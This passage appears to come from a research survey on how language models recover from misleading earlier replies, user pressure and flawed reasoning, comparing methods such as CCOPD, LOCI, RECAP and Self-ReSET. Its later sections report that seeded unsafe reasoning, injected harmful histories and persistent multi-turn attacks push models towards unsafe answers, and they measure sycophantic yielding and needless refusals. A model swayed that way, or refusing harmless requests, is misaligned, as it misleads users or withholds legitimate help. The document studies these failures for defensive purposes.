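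Chen and colleagues conclude that the model kept its ability to use a helpful history. The ratings fit that conclusion, but they would be much the same if the model had stopped reading its own replies. Correct solutions to the same word problem resemble one another, so a model that solves the problem from the user's messages alone will write steps that resemble a good earlier reply and differ from a bad one. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need a task whose answer depends on something in the earlier reply.

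Lin and colleagues tested CCOPD by extending the mathematics problems so that the model needs a result from the assistant's side of the conversation. The trained model scored 82.5 percent on both the original and the extended problems, so CCOPD does not make a model ignore its own messages.

Lin and colleagues call this a narrow check. It covers only the trained model, so it can't show whether training made the model better or worse at using such a result. It also misses the harder and more common case of a reply that contains both a correct calculation and an invented assumption, like the one in which the model works out John's 24 hours of therapy and then brings up insurance. The planted-wrong-answer test doesn't cover that case either, since all the planted content was false.

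The attention measurements in the same study also leave open whether the model learned to tell a misleading history from a useful one. After training, the model attended more to the user's facts relative to its own earlier claims. But in these tasks every fact that matters comes from the user, so the model may have become better at identifying relevant information, or it may favor the user's messages regardless of relevance. Researchers could test which explanation is right by putting one correct and one incorrect intermediate result in the same earlier reply, then asking a final question that requires the correct one.

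### When the user takes a claim back

Two evaluations from September 2026 examine conversations in which the most useful part is a correction near the end. Neither tests a model trained on misleading histories, but both are harder tests for such models than the sharded benchmark.

In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, retractions and similar instructions rarely undid the effect of a user's pressure towards a wrong option. One question asks whether toads are frogs, and the correct option is that technically they are. The user insists that they are different species, then asks the model to ignore this and answer from factual knowledge, but the model still answers that they are different species. The probabilities that Shnaidman reports for the wrong option show how much the size of the failure varies:

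| Probability of the wrong option (percent) | Clean conversation | Under pressure | After the reset instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro | 9.1 | 91.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 8.4 | 95.7 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 8.1 | 97.1 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, common misconceptions | 9.6 | 92.6 | 10.7 |

In the last row, the instruction undid nearly all the damage. The same model recovered much less on the harder exam, which again suggests that a model needs some knowledge of its own to fall back on.

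Shnaidman also removed the pressure a piece at a time in five of the worst cases. With every message in place, the wrong option had 46.2 percentage points more probability than in a clean conversation. This gap fell to 40.8 points without the strongest message and to 27.8 without the moderate ones as well. It returned to zero only when no pressure was left. Merely mentioning the wrong answer did far less harm than having a user advocate it, so the effect doesn't depend only on which words appear in the input.

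Adding trusted evidence while leaving the whole history in place gave an average accuracy of 92.9 percent, compared with 36.8 percent after a plain reset. Shnaidman took the evidence from the answer key, which is close to giving the model the answer, and the wrong option ended up less likely than in a clean conversation. Still, the result shows that a false history need not be deleted if the model also has good enough information. The experiment can't show whether the user's words or the model's own did the lasting damage, because the pressured conversations include the model's replies agreeing with the user.

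The second evaluation comes from a different group than CCOPD. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash ambiguous requests for writing, planning and code, followed by a clarification. For example, a user wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant writes it for a board meeting. The user then explains that the review is an engineering postmortem about a failed launch. The assistant adds causes and fixes but still plays down the failure as it would for a board.

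In coding tasks, 93.5 percent of the replies acknowledged the clarification and 86.4 percent revised the work accordingly, so at least 7 percent acknowledged it without revising. In writing tasks, more replies revised the work (94.3 percent) than acknowledged the clarification (84.0 percent). The failure described in the paper's title does occur, but it is fairly uncommon by this measure. Leftovers from the first interpretation were most common in code, where an early guess can determine a program's whole structure.

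The effect of order was larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 54.2 percent of the tasks when it received the full information at once, 50.0 percent when the clarified version came first, and 42.8 percent when the ambiguous version came first. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 62.3 percent with the full information at once and 45.7 percent with the ambiguous version first. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all of these results, including its own.

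Summarizing the history raised success from 43.2 to 48.7 percent but left more traces of the wrong interpretation, because 62.5 percent of the summaries recorded an open question as if the user had settled it. In a small test, telling the model to discard its assumptions and rebuild from the clarified request raised success from 17.5 to 27.5 percent and removed the traces the judge could detect. Instructions did worse in Shnaidman's experiment, perhaps because a retraction only withdraws a false answer, while a clarification also specifies what the user wants.

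### Repairing only the turn that went wrong

If a program could find the one misleading statement in a history, it could remove it and leave the rest for the model to use. A test by Lin and colleagues on the untrained Qwen3-8B suggests that this would be enough in many cases. They hid only the unsupported numbers and premature answers in the model's earlier replies. This moved the model clearly towards the right answer in 324 cases where it had favoured its own earlier wrong one, and changed almost nothing in 213 cases where it already favoured the right one. But they could identify those statements only by comparing them with the complete task.

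In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) try to find the mistake without that help. Their method, LOCI, leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses a separate program to list the conclusions the assistant draws from each exchange. Suppose a user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant wrongly concludes that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. When the user later rejects a flight the assistant proposes, the rejection shows that some conclusion is wrong but not which one.

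LOCI gives each conclusion *i* a score for how likely it is to have ruled out what the user wants:

*c*ᵢ = Σₓ *b*(*x*) × (1 − *ℓ*ᵢ(*x*)).

- *x* is one of the possible flights, leaving out the rejected one.
- *ℓ*ᵢ(*x*) is 1 if conclusion *i* allows flight *x*, and 0 if it rules it out.
- *b*(*x*) is the estimated probability that the user wants flight *x*.

To estimate *b*(*x*), the program gives each flight a weight. If all flights were equally likely at the start, the weight is the product of one factor for each conclusion. If the conclusion allows the flight, the factor is ρ, the assumed reliability of a conclusion. Otherwise it is (1 − ρ) × *q*, where *q* reflects how easily a misreading could have produced that conclusion. The program then scales the weights to add up to 1.

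Suppose the assistant has recorded "before 6 p.m." and "non-stop", and four flights remain. Two of them break only the time condition, one breaks only the non-stop condition, and one breaks both. With ρ = 0.9 and *q* = 1, the first three each have a weight of 0.09 and the last has 0.01, for a total of 0.28. The time condition scores 0.19/0.28, or 0.68, and the non-stop condition scores 0.10/0.28, or 0.36. The scores can add to more than 1 because both conditions may be wrong.

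The program then acts on the highest score. If that score is low, the program keeps everything. If it is high, the program deletes the conclusion without asking. If it is in between, the program asks the user to confirm. Here it would probably ask about the departure time, delete that condition if the user says it is wrong, and keep "non-stop".

Morosini and colleagues tested LOCI on a guessing game in which Llama-3.1-8B played both the assistant and the user and made its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, LOCI needed an average of 8.1 further questions, checks and wrong guesses to reach the right answer. Checking the most recent conclusions first took 20.2, and starting over took 41.8. Recovery also took longer when Llama chose which conclusions to check. With the same checking procedure for both, LOCI needed 41.1 percent fewer steps, so a model that has misread a user seems to be bad at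 locating its mistake.

The saving was smaller in dialogues about hotels and similar bookings, where the researchers planted the errors. LOCI ranked a wrong conclusion first in 75.8 percent of cases, compared with 65.5 percent for the next best method, but recovering with it took 2.63 steps, compared with 3.17 for starting over. Deleting every suspect conclusion without checking worked even better than the cautious policy in these dialogues. The user could restore a lost detail by answering one question, so deleting good history did little harm.

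LOCI needs much more structure than training does. Someone must supply a finite list of things the user might want, and the right one must be on it, which is reasonable for flights but not for an essay. The user also has to reject a proposal before any repair starts, and in the tests the user's confirmations are always correct. LOCI also assumes that the user wants the same thing throughout, so it would treat a change from a morning to an evening departure as a misreading. RLSTA and CCOPD need none of this once training is over, but they don't show which earlier statement the model has set aside. Morosini and colleagues did not compare LOCI with a trained model. Booking dialogues would suit such a comparison, because the possible answers are known and some of what the assistant has recorded is worth keeping.

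## Training models to recover from unsafe reasoning

When a model reasons at length before it answers, a bad start to that reasoning can mislead it much as a bad earlier reply does in a conversation. Peng, Chen and colleagues train models to recover when the bad start is unsafe, not just incorrect (*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, 2025). Chen and colleagues followed that paper's procedure when generating bad mathematics conversations.

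Peng and colleagues first measured how easily reasoning becomes unsafe, using five models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model. They took the first 200 words that the weakest model wrote about each of 313 harmful requests and had the other four continue from there. The four models' average share of safe answers fell from 58 to 37 percent. When the opening came from the safest of the five, the average for the other four rose from 44 to 64 percent. The models followed both good and bad reasoning, as Chen and colleagues found with earlier replies.

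### Starting from a flawed opening

The training method, RECAP, uses two kinds of flawed opening for the model's reasoning. For harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter model with weak safety training writes five candidate lines of reasoning, and a classifier helps to pick an unsafe one. For harmless requests that sound risky, a version of the same model that the researchers made overcautious writes reasoning that leans towards refusal. The researchers cut off both kinds after 500 words. In one published example, the user asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program, and the opening describes the request as unsafe. The model has to continue from that opening and still explain how to stop the program.

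The training set contains 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones and 3,000 mathematics problems. Half of the harmful and harmless requests come with a flawed opening. The other half and all the mathematics problems start normally. These normal starts matter because a model that always starts from someone else's reasoning gets no practice at starting well by itself. In a separate experiment, giving flawed openings to all harmful requests instead of three quarters of them reduced safe answers on disguised requests from 85.8 to 80.4 percent and increased refusals of harmless requests.

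Peng and colleagues train with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and sample 16 answers to each prompt. Only the tokens that the model writes after the opening count in training, so it doesn't learn to produce the flawed part. The reward depends on the request and the final answer:

- For a harmful request, a safety classifier gives a score that rises with how safe the answer seems.
- For a harmless request, a judge model gives 1 point if the answer complies, 0.5 if that is unclear and 0 if it refuses.
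- For a mathematics problem, a verifier checks the result.

This reward doesn't score the reasoning, so a safe answer gets the full reward even if the reasoning before it contains harmful details. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same kind of flawed openings but adds a reward for the reasoning.

The training works only if the openings are unsafe. After training with unsafe openings, Llama-8B, one of the DeepSeek models, gave safe answers to 89.5 percent of disguised harmful requests, compared with 63.4 percent after training without openings and 33.9 percent after training with safe ones. When the opening is safe, the model can earn the reward by continuing the reasoning it was given, so it doesn't learn to correct unsafe reasoning. Chen and colleagues discard harmless conversations for a similar reason.

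### Safety, refusals and mathematics

The main comparison is with ordinary DAPO on the same 5,000 prompts, with results averaged over three runs. The first four rows show the share of safe answers to harmful requests, the next two show the share of harmless requests that the model helped with, and the last three show its success in mathematics.

| Percent | Llama-8B, untrained | Llama-8B, DAPO | Llama-8B, RECAP | Qwen-14B, untrained | Qwen-14B, DAPO | Qwen-14B, RECAP |
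|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Direct requests, flawed opening | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Disguised requests (Fortress) | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 | 57.9 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Harmless requests (XSTest) | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
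| Harmless requests (Fortress) | 90.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
| MATH500 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 90.3 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| AIME 2024, best of 16 tries | 70.0 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning already handles plain harmful requests almost perfectly. RECAP's advantage is 18 to 19 points when the answer starts from flawed reasoning and 12 to 18 points on disguised requests. The gain on disguised requests is more interesting because those tests don't supply the flawed reasoning. A disguised request can lead the model to reason unsafely on its own, and RECAP seems to teach it to correct that reasoning. On WildJailbreak, the RECAP model reconsidered its reasoning in 74.2 percent of cases, compared with 43.9 percent for the DAPO model.

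The safety gain doesn't seem to be an artefact of the automatic judge, GPT-4o. Three people rated 250 answers and found 92.8 percent of RECAP's safe, compared with 82.0 percent of DAPO's. GPT-4o's percentages were within one percentage point of theirs.

The evidence on needless refusal is less consistent. Most of RECAP's advantage comes from Llama-8B, which became much more likely to refuse harmless requests after DAPO training. But when Peng and colleagues left out the mathematics problems, the DAPO version helped with 90.4 percent of the XSTest requests and the RECAP version with 92.0 percent. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always cause the problem that RECAP avoids. RECAP didn't harm performance in mathematics, but its lead over DAPO there is too small to show an improvement.

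### When the flawed reasoning comes back

Peng and colleagues also reinserted the flawed opening after the model had recovered from it. The RECAP version of Llama-8B gave safe answers 98.7 percent of the time after one round and 97.4 percent after three, while the DAPO version's rate fell from 79.2 to 69.7 percent. When the flawed text replaced the model's entire reasoning, the rates were 98.1 percent for RECAP and 70.3 percent for DAPO.

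The gain also held when the flawed text came from another model. The test and training openings came from different models in the same family. In a further experiment, Qwen3-4B gave safe answers to 89.9 percent of WildJailbreak requests after training on openings by a small Llama model, compared with 90.7 percent after training on openings by a Qwen model and 80.7 percent after DAPO. Chen and colleagues also found that models can learn from each other's bad conversations.

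A model's own unsafe reasoning seems to be much harder to escape. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a reimplementation of RECAP with a method that trains on each model's current mistakes. During training, a safety classifier marks the point where the model's reasoning first becomes unsafe. The program stores the text up to that point, later has the model continue from it, and rewards a safe final answer. New failures replace old ones, much as in the terminal agent's recovery training.

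The table shows the average share of safe answers on four tests of disguised requests, and the share when each model had to continue from 500 tokens of its own unsafe reasoning.

| Safe answers (percent) | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, disguised requests | 74.9 | 78.3 | 90.6 |
| Qwen-7B, own unsafe reasoning | 13.0 | 19.8 | 45.0 |
| Llama-8B, disguised requests | 86.3 | 91.1 | 94.4 |
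| Llama-8B, own unsafe reasoning | 22.0 | 45.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, disguised requests | 81.6 | 80.2 | 91.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, own unsafe reasoning | 43.4 | 40.6 | 83.0 |

RECAP's lead over DAPO is much smaller here than in the original experiments, and it disappears for Qwen3-8B. RECAP also helped with more harmless requests than DAPO in only one of the three models. The smaller lead may be partly due to a stronger DAPO baseline. Zhang and colleagues ran DAPO for six passes over the data instead of one, and on Llama-8B it reached 87.8 percent on WildJailbreak, compared with 72.9 percent in the original study. They also had to rebuild RECAP from its description because the code was not yet public.

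When the flawed text was written may matter more than which model wrote it. For Qwen-7B, RECAP's unsafe openings came from the untrained version of the same model, yet the trained model rarely recovered from its own unsafe reasoning. Self-ReSET may get better results because it updates its openings as the model's mistakes change, but it also cuts each opening at the first unsafe point instead of at a fixed length, and no experiment separates the two effects. The mistakes in this test probably came from the untrained model, as in PivotOPD's replays, so the scores don't show how well each version recovers from the mistakes it still makes.

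### How this differs from a bad conversation

RECAP trains a model to recover from an error in an unfinished answer, so the model can reconsider before it replies to the user, and the request doesn't change in the meantime. In the conversation methods, the user has already received the reply containing the error and has usually added or corrected a fact since then. To recover, the model has to abandon the bad line of thought, use the new fact, and keep whatever was right before.

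In both cases, the input presents the flawed text as the model's own, whoever wrote it. RECAP takes the flawed text from models that the researchers chose or trained for their bad reasoning. Chen and colleagues also used another model's histories for most of the models they trained, but that model made its errors while trying to solve the problem. MAIGO and Self-ReSET use errors made by the current version of the model being trained.

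The largest difference is in what counts as recovery. The physical therapy conversation has only one correct answer, 3,000 dollars, whereas any safe answer to a harmful request earns a high reward, so a model can succeed by ignoring its earlier reasoning altogether. The overcautious openings keep it from refusing everything, much as users who were right did in the persuasion experiments. But every opening in RECAP's training is misleading, so the model is never rewarded for building on a good one. Peng and colleagues report no test of whether RECAP-trained models still benefit from good reasoning that someone else began. If a model learned to ignore earlier reasoning in a conversation, it could discard correct work along with the mistakes.

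### Harmful replies earlier in a conversation

None of these experiments tests whether a model trained with RECAP or Self-ReSET stays safe when an earlier turn of the conversation contains a harmful reply. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models became less safe as a persistent simulated attacker kept talking to them. Nearly all of their replies were safe at the start, but only about 45 percent were by the eleventh turn. In a longer run, replies kept getting less safe even as more of the attacker's messages became harmless. This suggests that the earlier turns were partly responsible, though nobody tested this by editing them.

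Models sometimes return to safe replies without special training. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) analysed 597 conversations in which students tried to get unsafe replies from a 7-billion-parameter model. They found unsafe replies in 202 conversations and a later safe reply in 87 of those. These figures overstate recovery, because a safe reply counted even if the user had switched to a harmless request. The classifier used to judge whole conversations also agreed with human labels only 77 percent of the time.

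Safety training on single requests can carry over to conversations, but success on single requests doesn't guarantee it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, prove that two models can have the same loss on single-request preference pairs while one gives an unsafe reply at every turn of a conversation and the other never does. They also derive a limit on the expected number of unsafe replies:

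[1 − ρ × (1 − *e*^(2ε − Δ))] × *B* + *L*.

- *B* is the risk that the starting model would run in the conversations that the trained model gets into.
- ρ is the share of that risk at points that match a training example with the same harmful aim and on which training worked.
- Δ measures how strongly training suppressed unsafe text in those examples, by a factor of at least *e*^Δ.
- ε measures how far the chance of unsafe text can differ between a conversation and its matching example, by a factor of up to *e*^ε.
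- *L* is any risk that training added elsewhere.

If ρ is 0.8, Δ is 3, ε is 0.5 and *L* is zero, the limit is 31 percent of *B*. If ε is 1.5 instead, the limit is *B*, so training guarantees no reduction. A harmful earlier reply could raise ε, because it makes the conversation less like the single request in the training data. Some of the protection still carries over to multi-turn attacks. In experiments with five models, the researchers' single-request method reduced the average success rate of seven such attacks to 29.0 percent, compared with 52.8 percent for earlier methods.

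*Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu, 2026) comes closest to applying RECAP's idea to earlier turns. It first tests four reasoning models, without further training, on histories of unrelated exchanges containing unsafe reasoning and replies. With the longest histories, unsafe final answers rose from an average of 23.0 to 81.1 percent. When the histories contained the unsafe replies without the reasoning, the rate was only 17.5 percent. The effect therefore seems to depend on the visible reasoning, which standard interfaces usually don't let users insert into a model's earlier turns.

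Zhou and colleagues train the model on such histories, including some full of needless refusals, with safe and helpful final answers as the targets. The method works with either SFT or GRPO. They report that it made models safer and more helpful, even under attacks absent from training, without lowering their general performance. This is good evidence that a model can learn to resist harmful earlier turns by training on them directly, but it doesn't show that practice with flawed reasoning inside one answer has the same effect.

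Two other methods train on whole conversations. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) turns single requests with images into dialogues of up to ten turns and trains on them with multi-turn GRPO, which made models safer in conversation than training on single requests did. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the user's intent and make an explicit safety decision before it replies, then rewards that decision at the turn where the harmful request arrives. It had the best multi-turn safety in a controlled comparison but modestly reduced helpfulness.

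Researchers could test how well RECAP generalizes by giving models trained with it and Zhou and colleagues' models the same stored conversations, each containing one unsafe reply. Half of the conversations could continue with a harmful request, and half with a harmless question that can only be answered using a correct detail from an earlier turn. The harmless questions would show whether a model stays safe only by ignoring everything it wrote earlier.
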